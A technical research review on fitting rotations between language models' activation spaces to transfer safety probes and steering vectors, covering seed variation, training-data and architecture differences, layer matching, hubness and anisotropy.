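Nelson and colleagues also measured how closely simple maps could align two seeds of Pythia-160M. The average error, as a share of the spread of the activations, was 0.219 with a permutation, 0.150 with a rotation and one scale factor, and 0.131 with an unrestricted linear map. The rotation with scaling achieved 78% of the linear map's improvement over the permutation. They measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the maps, which favours the linear map because it has more freedom.

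Image autoencoders provide weaker evidence. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) connected the encoder from one seed to the decoder from another. This failed with ordinary coordinates, but describing each image by its similarities to a set of reference images reduced the error by a factor of 5 to 35. Rotation doesn't change these similarities, so the result is consistent with a rotation between seeds. However, the networks had been trained to use these descriptions, and that training may have made the networks more alike.

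### SAEs also depend on their own seed

Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features if their seeds differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that large SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs are more consistent, based on a comparison with results from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025).

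| Features in the SAE | Share with a match in another seed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
| 512 | 92% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 4,096 | 87% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 16,384 | about 75% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| 32,768 | 55% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

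The studies used different models and matching rules, so only the three rows from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* are directly comparable.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the features that rarely reappeared across seeds still spanned similar subspaces. The SAEs seem to pick different directions within roughly the same subspace. Removing these unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did.

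Two features that match well may still affect a model differently. Li compared the effect of removing a feature from an image model with the effect of removing its match, which came from a sparse autoencoder trained with another seed. The effects were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

Differences between two models' SAE features may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the models. Using a rotation to transfer a single SAE from one model to the other avoids this problem. McCann's feature correlations came from a single SAE, so SAE instability can't explain why they remained low.

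### Larger models

McCann leaves testing models with more than 10 billion parameters to future work. Fitting the rotation would take little compute, but it requires at least two seeds of the same large model, and few developers train or release them. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another team trained ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but did not release the checkpoints. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model but compared only their task scores. The averages were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but models with nearly equal scores can have quite different activations.

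None of these studies transferred a probe or a rotated steering vector from one seed to another, even in a small model. The public Pythia seeds would allow both tests.

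## Do different architectures and training data behave like distant languages?

Models trained identically except for the random seed differ only by chance. Models from different developers also differ in training text, size, architecture and tokenizer, and any of these might make orthogonal alignment worse, as distance between languages does for word vectors. The evidence is strongest for training text and much weaker for architecture, because models with different architectures nearly always differ in other ways too.

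### Models that share no language

Zhou and colleagues tested language distance directly by comparing single-language models across all 36 pairs of nine languages. Most of the models come from Goldfish, a family of small transformers. Every model has the same architecture, 125 million parameters and about 1,000 MB of training text, adjusted for how much information a megabyte carries in each language. The models share no vocabulary and no training text. English text mixed into the other eight corpora can't explain much of the models' similarity, because it made up at most 0.1% of the lines sampled from any of them.

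One study compared models of nine languages in pairs, running translations of the same sentences through both models and measuring the similarity of their last layers with CKA. The score averaged 0.76, compared with 0.18 when the sentences were paired at random. It was 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Of the five predictors tested, distance in syntax was the best, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The correlation for distance on the family tree of languages was only −0.37. For these models, similar grammar seems to matter more than common ancestry, but the two kinds of distance overlap, and the 36 pairs are far from independent because they share the same nine languages.

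The range from 0.82 to 0.64 probably overstates the effect of distance. Both figures appear to be averages over four collections of translated sentences, and scores differ between collections. English and Chinese score 0.82 on FLORES but 0.43 on Tatoeba. On FLORES, which has the same sentences in all nine languages, scores range only from 0.86 to 0.76.

Zhou and colleagues then fitted a rotation for each pair on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on 1,000 others. At the last layer, a sentence's rotated activation was closest to that of its own translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 81.4% for an affine map, which is an unconstrained linear map plus an offset. Accuracy was higher in the middle layers, where distant languages did almost as well as close ones. The table shows the results from the best layer for each pair beside the word-translation scores that Patra and colleagues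 got with orthogonal maps.

| English to | Words translated correctly | Sentences matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| French | 81% | 98.1% |
| Russian | 52% | 98.7% |
| Chinese | 43% | 97.7% |
| Arabic | – | 92.2% |

The tasks in the two columns differ in difficulty. Picking a sentence about a particular event out of a few thousand others is easier than picking a word out of a whole vocabulary full of near-synonyms and inflected forms. But a rotation could not match 98% of the sentences if the Chinese and English models arranged meanings in very different shapes.

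The rotation still fits loosely. At layer 8, the error it left was 79% to 93% as large as the target activations. Only 7% to 12% of the squared error lay in the ten directions where the target's activations were strongest, so the rotation matched the main directions fairly well and most of the others badly. That is enough to recognise a sentence, but a probe whose direction lies mostly among the weaker ones could still fail.

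### Does the rotated activation work inside the other model?

To test whether the target model can use a rotated activation, Zhou and colleagues used prompts about capital cities. They gave the English model a prompt about one country and a model of another language a prompt about a different country. In every layer from a chosen one to the last, they replaced the second model's activations at the country's name with rotated activations from the English model. They had fitted the rotations on whole sentences and did not refit them for this task.

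The English model's answer became more probable in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. When the replacement came from the target model's own run on the other country, the figure was 76% to 98%. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations gave about 50%, and unrotated English activations gave less than that.

This score counts any rise in probability as a success, so a success doesn't mean the model gave the new answer. Zhou and colleagues also picked the starting layer separately for each language, partly based on how well the rotation worked. With a fixed starting layer, the German result was 80% instead of 85%. On six other kinds of fact, such as which city a landmark is in, the rotation succeeded in 47% to 79% of cases and always beat the random vectors, although three of the six sets were too small to be conclusive.

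### More text or closer languages?

Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard argued that much of the apparent effect of language distance on word vectors was due to a shortage of text. Goldfish allows a similar test because it has models for each language trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 MB of text. Average agreement between languages rose at every step. The rise from 10 to 100 MB could partly reflect model size, which increases from 39 to 125 million parameters, but agreement also rose from 5 to 10 MB and from 100 to 1,000 MB, where model size stays the same. Models that predicted their own language poorly also tended to agree less with the others.

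As with word vectors, undertraining therefore harms alignment between language models but can't be the only cause of poor alignment. Syntactic distance predicted agreement among models trained on equal amounts of text, and adding it to model quality improved the prediction. This conclusion may not hold with more training text, since 1,000 MB is very little for current models and Zhou and colleagues did not see agreement level off.

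### One architecture, different text

Most people who want to transfer a safety tool from one model to another have two models that both handle English, so the closest thing to a language difference between them is a difference in training text. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) varies that text while keeping the architecture and tokenizer fixed. It compares 25 GPT-2-small models, five trained on each of five corpora: simple English stories, Python programs, C functions, and the same C functions as assembly language and as machine code.

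Parra ran one set of English sentences through all the models. From the fifth of the twelve layers on, models trained on English from different seeds had an average CKA of 0.90 with each other. The average between an English-trained and a code-trained model was 0.39 lower, or about 0.5. This difference was only 0.06 at the first layer, so it grew with depth.

The code models also differed among themselves. Python and C scored 0.50, while Python and machine code scored 0.23. C and assembly were the closest pair, at 0.62. Their corpora contain the same programs in two notations, like a text and its translation, so shared content may have kept those models closer together.

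Untrained copies of the network score 0.67 with each other, so training on English and on code left the models less alike than no training would have. This is as close as the evidence comes to a counterpart of distant languages, but it is an extreme case. The code models had seen very little English, and the training budget covered the Python corpus nearly seven times but only a third of the assembly corpus. CKA can also be high because activations vary in only a few directions. The machine-code seeds scored 0.86 with each other, but about three directions accounted for nearly all of their variation, so a map fitted on these activations would capture little about the rest of the space.

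Competing general-purpose models may be more like Spanish and Italian than like English and Finnish, because their training data overlap. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied how much training data two models shared, using image networks and small GPT-style language models. In nearly every setting, the models became more similar as they shared more data. Similarity also rose when the two models learned more of the same tasks, which for language models meant more of the same kinds of text, from Shakespeare to program code. Li and colleagues point out that the makers of GPT, Llama and PaLM all drew on Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, as well as on Wikipedia and books.

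Even so, two English models trained on ordinary text can differ in their middle layers, where people usually place probes. Zhou and colleagues compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M, which has the same width, depth and number of attention heads but a different tokenizer, training corpus and training procedure. CKA between the two models was high in the first and last layers and dipped in the middle. Chinese versions of the two models showed the same dip. Between Goldfish models of different languages, a rotation matched the middle layers best. Changing the tokenizer, corpus and training procedure may therefore disturb the middle layers more than changing the language does, but Zhou and colleagues did not fit a rotation between Goldfish and Pythia.

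Nobody in this line of work has transferred a probe between models that differ only in their training data. Marchisio and colleagues found that accuracy fell by a quarter to a third for word vectors trained on mismatched text, but nobody has measured the equivalent loss for safety tools.

### Does architecture matter separately?

Five larger single-language models give a rough idea. They come from different research groups and have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues report these last-layer CKA scores, with an average of 0.18 for randomly paired sentences:

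| | English (GPT-NeoX) | Chinese (GPT-NeoX) | Portuguese (Llama) | Polish (Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (GPT-NeoX) | 0.70 | | | |
| Portuguese (Llama) | 0.84 | 0.69 | | |
| Polish (Qwen2.5) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 | |
| Italian (Mistral) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The names in brackets are the architectures. The English and Chinese models share an architecture and score 0.70, while the English and Portuguese models have different ones and score 0.84. If architecture were the main obstacle, the order would be reversed. The Polish model agrees least with all the others even though Polish, unlike Chinese, is related to English, so something about the model's design or training may be responsible. But all five models are variations on the same basic transformer, so the table doesn't show the effect of larger changes.

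*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports a failure across a larger architectural difference. Three of its models, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, let each token use only the tokens before it. The fourth, the encoder of FLAN-T5, also lets each token use the tokens after it. A small network trained to translate activations from one model to another picked the right question from 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time for pairs among the first three models. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, it did so 5% of the time, which is chance.

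FLAN-T5 also had different training data and a different training objective, so the failure can't be attributed to architecture alone. With 20 test questions, even the successes have wide margins of error, from 25% to 65% for the lower score. The similarity scores don't settle the cause either, because they change in opposite directions with training. CKA was 0.8 for untrained copies of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 but about 0.01, or almost no similarity, for the trained models. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. A score based on shared nearest neighbours rose from about 0.05 before training to between 0.18 and 0.30 after it.

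For designs without ordinary attention, the evidence is mostly indirect. Mamba and RWKV pass information along the text through a running summary instead of giving each token direct access to all the earlier ones. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applied the logit lens to both. This method multiplies a middle layer's vector by the output table to see which words score highest at that point. In transformers, the right words showed up only in about the last quarter of the layers, and Mamba and RWKV followed the same pattern. The study left steering them to future work. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' predictions with simple word statistics over the course of training and found consistent phases across all three factors. But models can make the same predictions and still have differently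 shaped representations, so we can't infer from either finding whether a rotation would align them.

Alpman and Altun directly tested a hybrid design, Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, another mechanism based on a running summary. Half of their first 12 model pairs included it. Across all 12, the median probe kept at least 86% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC on each of four main tasks. This result is encouraging, but the median could hide a weaker result for the hybrid.

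We still lack an experiment that trains two architectures on the same text with the same tokenizer and then fits a rotation between them. The closest is a comparison of Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, both trained on the Pile, a public text collection. According to *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025), the comparison used sparse autoencoders and found that layers at similar depths tended to be the most alike. This result identifies which layers correspond but doesn't measure how closely a rotation would fit them. The missing experiment would take little compute at the scale of Parra's models.

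### Families, sizes and chat training

In practice, models often differ in all these ways at once. The combined effect can be small. On pairs from different families, Alpman and Altun's rotated probes kept 87% to 99% of the native above-chance AUROC, and Armstrong and colleagues found that family made no difference to refusal steering once the prompts used to fit the map covered the tool. But they also cite a study by Syed in which a misalignment direction mapped across four families changed behaviour about as much as random directions did.

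Model size also seems to matter little. Armstrong and colleagues transferred a refusal direction from a Llama with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion and recovered 101% of the native effect. Transferring from the larger model to the smaller one recovered 96%. They mention a report by Agarwal that steering across architectures gets worse below about 1.7 billion parameters, but their own two smallest targets, with 1 and 1.5 billion, recovered 97% and 102%. They used ridge maps fitted partly on the kind of prompts the tool is meant for, so a rotation fitted on ordinary text could be more sensitive to size.

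Steering vectors can transfer poorly even between two models from the same family. Chen and colleagues took steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B and applied them to Gemma-2-9B. Each vector was meant to change the language of the model's reply. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as Gemma-2-9B's own, and for others it hardly worked at all. Few languages fell in between, so an average across languages would describe almost none of them.

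Developers train a base model, which only continues text, on instructions and replies to produce an instruction-tuned model. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, tools for truthfulness and sentiment recovered 93% to 101% of the native effect when transferred between base and instruction-tuned models. A direction for picking correct answers to school science questions recovered only 61% to 92%. That direction also recovered only 88% on average between instruction-tuned models, so part of the loss may come from the direction itself.

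### Which layer corresponds to which?

Word vectors have no layers, but a perfectly good rotation between two networks can look bad if it joins the wrong two layers.

The usual rule is to match layers by relative depth, so a layer halfway up one model is paired with a layer halfway up the other. Wolfram and Schein tested this rule on 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer of each model, they found the ten nearest neighbours of every text in a sample of 2,048. Layers at similar relative depths in two models shared more neighbours than layers at dissimilar depths, and the pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models.

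One of their examples also shows that the rule is approximate. For an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (31% of the way up the model) and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (48%) shared seven of their ten nearest texts. Llama's layer 30 (94%) and Gemma's layer 40 (95%) shared six. Llama's layers 10 and 30 shared none, so the choice of layer can matter more than the choice of model.

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learned how layers correspond between models instead of assuming it. Their method, MATCHA, estimates the activations at each layer of a target model from a weighted average of those at all layers of a source model, with weights that depend on the prompt. A single learned map, shared by all layers, then converts the average to the target model's coordinates. They trained it on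 about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

Most of the weight fell near the layer at the same relative depth, but it was spread over a band of neighbouring layers. When the models differed in depth, the band curved away from the straight line of equal relative depth in the middle of the network, as in Wolfram and Schein's example. MATCHA's advantage over matching by relative depth was largest for pairs from different families. Pairs that included Gemma had the weakest alignment, though the study had only one Gemma model.

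For probe transfer, they took a probe that detects wrong answers to trivia questions, translated a second model's activations into the space of the model the probe came from, and applied the probe there. These are the AUROC scores:

| The probe came from | Same relative depth | Learned layer map |
|---|---|---|
| A model of similar size | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| The smaller model | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| The larger model | 0.664 | 0.693 |

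The two methods differed only in the layer map, so the comparison is fair. The learned map added three or four hundredths in two cases and almost nothing in the other. It helped much more in retrieval, where the share of mapped activations closest to the right target rose from 73% to 83% for models of similar size. Probes may gain less because a probe needs only one direction, and a neighbouring layer often contains nearly the same one.

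The study didn't compare any rotations, so it doesn't show that they need learned layer maps. MATCHA uses one coordinate map for all layers, so mixing layers may help it more than it would help a separate rotation for each pair of layers. A MATCHA probe also takes more computation, because it needs activations from every layer and runs an extra network on each prompt, whereas a probe carried by a rotation is still a single direction in one layer.

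The best layer can also depend on the model and the steering vector. Armstrong and colleagues steered most of their models at the middle layer, but Qwen2.5-72B's native refusal direction worked only at three quarters of the model's depth. In Gemma-2-2B, a refusal direction works at the middle layer, but *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that a vector meant to make the model place Big Ben in Paris had no effect there and worked at layer 22 of 26. If a vector carried over from another model fails at the matching depth, it should therefore be compared with a native vector at the same layer before the failure is attributed to the map.

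### Tokenizers and chat templates

Tools that evaluate a whole prompt can avoid tokenizer differences by comparing last tokens or sentence averages, but tools that work on single words need a finer match. Zhou and colleagues averaged the activations of each word's tokens and paired words with their translations. CKA fell to 0.36, compared with 0.70 for sentence averages. Imperfect word matching probably explains some of the drop. Two English models wouldn't have that problem, because the words are the same even when the models split them into different tokens.

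Parra's models diverged even though they all used the same tokenizer, so sharing a tokenizer does not guarantee agreement. No experiment has changed only the tokenizer, so its separate effect is unknown.

Chat models wrap a user's message in a template of fixed text and markers, which differs between models. If the activation comes from the last token of the formatted prompt, that token is part of the template. Alpman and Altun's probes transferred well although each model kept its own template, so different templates need not prevent a rotation from working. Alpman and Altun didn't test whether a map fitted under one template works under another.

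Steering within a single model suggests that such a change could matter. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the same steering vector in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model also sees tool descriptions, format instructions and the results of earlier steps. Reaching half of the full effect in the agent setting took 21% more strength for Llama-3.1-8B and 37% less for Qwen2.5-7B. A strength chosen in chat can therefore be too weak for one model's agent and too strong for another's, even when the vector isn't mapped from a different model.

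## Do hubness and anisotropy cause the same trouble inside networks?

Hubness and anisotropy are two further problems with aligning word vectors, and language models have both. Hubness means that a few vectors are the nearest neighbours of very many others. Anisotropy means that vectors are spread unevenly across directions, often with a large shared mean. Hubness can distort some measurements of alignment, but it shouldn't affect a transferred probe or steering vector. Anisotropy can spoil the alignment map itself, and subtracting the mean removes only part of the problem.

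### How hubs arise

Random points in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance from one another. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points. In 300 dimensions, most are around 25 and none is below 20, whereas in 3 dimensions they start near zero.

In high dimensions, a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is much more likely to be a near neighbour of other points. Suppose every coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In 300 dimensions, typical points are 24.5 apart, give or take 1. A point 10% closer to the centre than usual is only about 23.3 from the others, so it is nearer to most of them than most other points are. In 3 dimensions, distances also vary by about 1, but being 10% closer to the centre shortens the typical distance only from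 2.45 to 2.33.

In 300 dimensions, fewer than one point in a hundred lies that close to the centre. Those few become hubs, while many other points are rarely a nearest neighbour. Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that hubs appear in many kinds of data and tend to lie close to the mean.

### Hubs in word translation

Hubs spoil translation by nearest neighbour. Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, fitted an unconstrained linear map from English to Italian. For each of 1,500 test words, they listed the 20 nearest words in a vocabulary of 200,000 Italian words. No Italian word appeared in more than 11 lists when they searched from the vectors of the correct Italian translations. When they searched from the mapped English vectors instead, the worst hubs appeared in 40 to 57 lists, depending on the version of the map.

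Many of the hubs were junk tokens. For example, the nearest neighbour of the mapped word *backwardness* was the date 11/09/2002, ahead of the correct *arretratezza*. To correct this, Dinu and colleagues reversed the search. For each Italian candidate, they ranked all the mapped English words by similarity to it, and chose the candidate for which *backwardness* ranked highest. A hub is close to so many English words that any particular one tends to rank low. With 5,000 training pairs, the reversed search raised accuracy from 30.3% to 37.7%.

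Shrinkage is a likely reason that mapped vectors suffer more from hubs than original ones. Least squares and ridge maps pull uncertain predictions toward the mean, where hubs tend to lie. In *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) found that using ridge regression to map the candidate answers into the space of the queries, instead of the reverse, produced fewer hubs and better word translation. A rotation doesn't shrink anything, so it should avoid this extra hubness, but it keeps any hubs the two spaces already have.

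The standard correction for rotations comes from the paper that introduced MUSE. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, replaced the cosine with a score called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y).

Here Wx is a mapped source word and y is a candidate translation. r_T(Wx) is the average cosine between Wx and its ten nearest target words, and r_S(y) is the average cosine between y and its ten nearest mapped source words. A hub has a high r_S, so its score drops more than the scores of other candidates.

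Suppose a mapped word has a cosine of 0.70 with a hub and 0.68 with its correct translation, and that r_T is 0.60. If r_S is 0.65 for the hub and 0.50 for the translation, the hub scores 1.40 − 0.60 − 0.65 = 0.15 and the translation scores 1.36 − 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.26, so the translation now ranks above the hub.

Conneau and colleagues fitted one rotation for each language pair on a 5,000-word dictionary and searched with both scores.

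| English to | Cosine | CSLS |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.4% | 81.4% |
| French | 74.9% | 81.1% |
| German | 68.4% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 47.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 40.6% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 22.1% | 29.3% |

For retrieving whole sentences from Italian to English, switching from plain cosines to CSLS raised accuracy from 53.5% to 69.5%. The rotation was the same, so some of the errors with plain cosines came from the search. But hubs don't explain why distant languages align worse, because the accuracy gap between Spanish and Chinese was 37 points with cosines and 39 with CSLS.

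### Where hubs matter in a language model

Applying a probe or a steering vector doesn't require searching for neighbours, so the result doesn't depend on which other activations are nearby. A rotation could therefore produce a space full of hubs and still transfer both probes and steering vectors perfectly.

Hubs can cause trouble for methods that search for nearest neighbours. One such method pairs the features of two sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions. Another scores a map by how often a mapped activation lies closest to its true partner, as Zhou and colleagues did with translated sentences. A third compares two models by the neighbours their activations share.

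Nielsen and colleagues measured hubness directly in five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran 50,000 short passages through each model and took the last-layer activation at the last token. They counted a passage as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others, ten times the average. The table shows results for passages from the Pile. Comparing activations by cosine is the same as scaling them to length one before measuring distance.

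| Model | Hubs by distance | Most lists one hub is in | Hubs by cosine | Most lists one hub is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 404 | 887 | 156 | 455 |
| Mistral-7B | 292 | 2,723 | 201 | 596 |
| OPT-6.7B | 181 | 700 | 180 | 707 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 279 | 34 | 164 |
| OLMo-7B | 41 | 220 | 41 | 220 |

These hubs are noise, since they tend to be neighbours of passages with unrelated meanings. Using cosines helped greatly in Pythia and Llama but not at all in OPT or OLMo. The number of hubs also grew during most of Pythia's training, from 0 at step 512 to 77 at step 4,000 and 484 at step 64,000. A score based on nearest neighbours could therefore get worse over training even if the underlying alignment didn't.

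Hubs don't harm the model's own next-token predictions. Some tokens rank near the top for thousands of passages, but these are common ones such as *the* and the comma, which are often right. On the Pile passages, Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was one of these hubs and 28% of the time otherwise.

Comparing the rows of the output table with each other, however, produces hubs that are mostly junk tokens, such as odd strings of punctuation. One token in Llama was among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 others by distance. Matching token vectors between models by nearest neighbour is therefore likely to produce false matches unless one corrects for hubs or drops such tokens first.

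All these measurements come from within a single model. For comparisons between models, Murphy and Brostow applied CSLS and a second correction to their alignment scores, and neither changed a score by more than 0.007. But they used 1,456 ordinary English words, which excludes the junk tokens and leaves far fewer candidates than the 200,000 words Conneau and colleagues searched. CSLS can still help with language-model vectors. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which looks for words that have no equivalent in another language, reports that CSLS found correct translations more often than plain cosines did.

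None of these studies measured hubs among SAE features. A feature that resembles many others could appear to be the best match for all of them, which would make two SAEs look more alike than they are. Allowing each feature only one partner would reduce this error, because a hub could then cause only one false match.

### Length and mean in word vectors

Anisotropy is harder to dismiss than hubness because it affects both the fitting of the map and the search afterwards. *Cross-Lingual BERT Contextual Embedding Space Mapping with Isotropic and Isometric Conditions* (Xu and Koehn, 2021) measures anisotropy by the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors, which is 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions. For a large set of unit vectors, this average is almost exactly the squared length of their mean, so it is high when the vectors share a large mean.

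A rotation can't align two spaces exactly if their average cosines differ. Suppose the average cosine between word vectors is 0.5 in one language and 0.3 in the other. A rotation preserves every cosine, so the cosines of matching pairs will still differ by at least 0.2 on average. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos, so the squared distances will differ by at least 0.4 on average.

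Xu and Koehn found this problem in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. They used separate models for English, German, Dutch and Arabic, and represented each word by averaging its activations over many sentences. The English and German vectors were both crowded into a small part of the space, but to different degrees. Because these vectors come from a network's activations, the study helps connect findings about word vectors to the activations that probes use.

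Xu and Koehn's remedy was iterative normalization, which removes the differences in length and mean that a rotation can't correct. Zhang and colleagues, who devised it for word vectors, tested how much it matters by fitting rotations on the same dictionaries with different preprocessing. They used CSLS throughout, so hubs are unlikely to explain the differences in their results.

| English to | No preprocessing | One round | Five rounds |
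|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.7% | 12.3% | 44.3% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 41.1% | 44.2% |
| Hindi | 33.3% | 34.0% | 36.7% |
| Turkish | 44.9% | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| Danish | 54.0% | 54.9% | 58.4% |
| German | 73.5% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Spanish | 81.4% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

Japanese scored only 2% on raw vectors, mostly because of lengths and means that a rotation can't change. The low score therefore doesn't prove that English and Japanese have incompatible shapes. After five rounds of normalization, Japanese did as well as Chinese, though both still scored far below Spanish.

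In the raw Japanese vectors, for example, the word for *cat* was among the nearest neighbours of the word for *girl*, but not in the English ones. After normalization, a word meaning *pretty girl* took its place. Normalization didn't damage the English vectors, whose agreement with human ratings of word similarity stayed about the same or improved on four tests.

Iterative normalization also helped unconstrained maps. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear map directly to give correct translations high CSLS scores, without requiring it to be orthogonal. Its English-to-Spanish accuracy was 50.5% on raw vectors and 83.9% after iterative normalization. The map evidently didn't learn to make up for the poorly prepared space, though a flexible map can in principle do so.

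### What a shared mean does to the fit

Suppose someone fits a rotation between two networks without first centring the activations. The Procrustes formula works from the matrix C, the sum of the products bᵢaᵢᵀ over all anchors. If μ_A and μ_B are the two anchor means and n is the number of anchors, leaving out the centring adds an extra term:

C_uncentred = C_centred + nμ_Bμ_Aᵀ.

The extra term favors rotations that turn one mean toward the other. When the means are much longer than the differences between anchors, this term can outweigh everything else. The following example has four anchors, and both models have a mean of (10, 0).

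| Anchor | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11, 0) | (10, 1) |
| 2 | (9, 0) | (10, −1) |
| 3 | (10, 1) | (9, 0) |
| 4 | (10, −1) | (11, 0) |

After centring, the target vectors are the source vectors rotated by 90 degrees. For instance, anchor 1 goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The Procrustes formula finds this rotation with zero error.

Without centring, C has rows (400, −2) and (2, 0). A rotation by θ now scores 400 cos θ + 4 sin θ, which is largest at 0.6 degrees. The best rotation is this small because the means already pointed the same way and outweigh the differences between the anchors. A probe that measures the first coordinate in the source should measure the second in the target, but after this rotation it still measures almost exactly the first.

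The usual measure of error would not reveal this problem. The squared error is about 8, compared with a total squared length of 404 for the target vectors. The rotation therefore appears to explain 98% of the target, even though it explains none of the variation between prompts, which is what a probe needs.

The damage is usually smaller in higher dimensions than in this two-dimensional case. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the rotation has to turn one mean onto the other, but it can still match most of the remaining directions correctly. A tool would then work worse mainly to the extent that its direction overlaps with one of the means. We can't assume that this overlap is small, so centring is safer.

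Centring adds no computation at run time, because subtracting a fixed vector only changes a probe's threshold. It also leaves a mean-difference direction unchanged, because the subtracted vector cancels between the two class averages. Logistic regression can be more sensitive. Alpman and Altun note that their software penalised the constant term as well as the weights, so the choice of mean could change the learned direction.

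The best evidence that centring matters for probes comes from relative representations, a method that fits no rotation. It describes an activation by its cosines with a set of anchors. Rotating a space doesn't change these cosines, so a probe trained on them in one model can run directly on those from another. Alpman and Altun trained such probes on one collection of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model, and tested them on another collection. AUROC was 0.43 with raw activations, worse than guessing, and 0.61 after centring.

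They attribute the failure to a difference between the average anchor and the average test prompt, which shifted the cosines and sometimes reversed the meaning of the probe's score. Centring helped in five of their seven tests and slightly hurt in the other two. They centred the activations for every rotation they fitted, so the study doesn't show how much worse an uncentred rotation would have performed.

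The only evidence on activation lengths is a small, indirect result. Alpman and Altun also tested a version of relative representations that combines all layers, whose activations can differ greatly in length. Scaling each layer's activations to length one raised the median AUROC of transferred probes from 0.712 to 0.735.

Full iterative normalization would be harder to use with a probe than centring, because it multiplies each activation by a different factor and so can't be folded into the threshold. The monitor would have to repeat every round on each new activation, using the means stored from the anchors, before applying the probe, though this takes little compute. Some of the length information that normalization removes may also be unnecessary, since each layer normalizes the residual stream before using it, although length does affect how much later layers can change the vector's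 direction. No one has tested whether iterative normalization improves a rotated probe between modern language models.

### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

Centring removes a value that is large on every prompt, but not a coordinate whose large value changes from prompt to prompt. Murphy and Brostow looked for such outlier coordinates in 17 language models, requiring a variance more than ten times the median and a large weight in one of the main directions of variation. They found them in the mid-depth activations of 5 models and the late-layer activations of 7.

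An outlier direction can distort the rotation because Procrustes gives more weight to directions with more variance. Each pair of directions adds its correlation, multiplied by both standard deviations, to the sum that Procrustes maximizes. Suppose most directions in both models have a standard deviation of 1, but one source direction has a standard deviation of 30. If it correlates by chance at 0.1 with an ordinary target direction, pairing the two adds 0.1 × 30 × 1 = 3. Pairing that target direction with its perfect match adds only 1, so the sum favors the wrong pair.

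If both models have an outlier direction and the two correspond, the rotation can match them and still fit the other directions properly. But the outliers will dominate any overall measure of fit. If both have a standard deviation of 30, matching them perfectly adds 900 to the total, as much as 900 perfectly matched directions with a standard deviation of 1.

Large values can also occur on particular tokens. In many language models, the first token of a text and sometimes a few others have enormous values in one or two coordinates, which researchers call massive activations. If the anchors include both these tokens and ordinary ones, the difference between the two groups adds a huge amount of variance, even though the enormous values hardly vary among themselves. Centring can't remove this variance, because the mean lies between the two groups.

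Alpman and Altun, and Armstrong and colleagues, used only the last token of each prompt, which keeps the first token out of the fit. Averaging over every token includes it, although Zhou and colleagues gave early tokens less weight. In video models, Murphy and Brostow discarded, as a precaution, any position whose activation was more than four times the median length.

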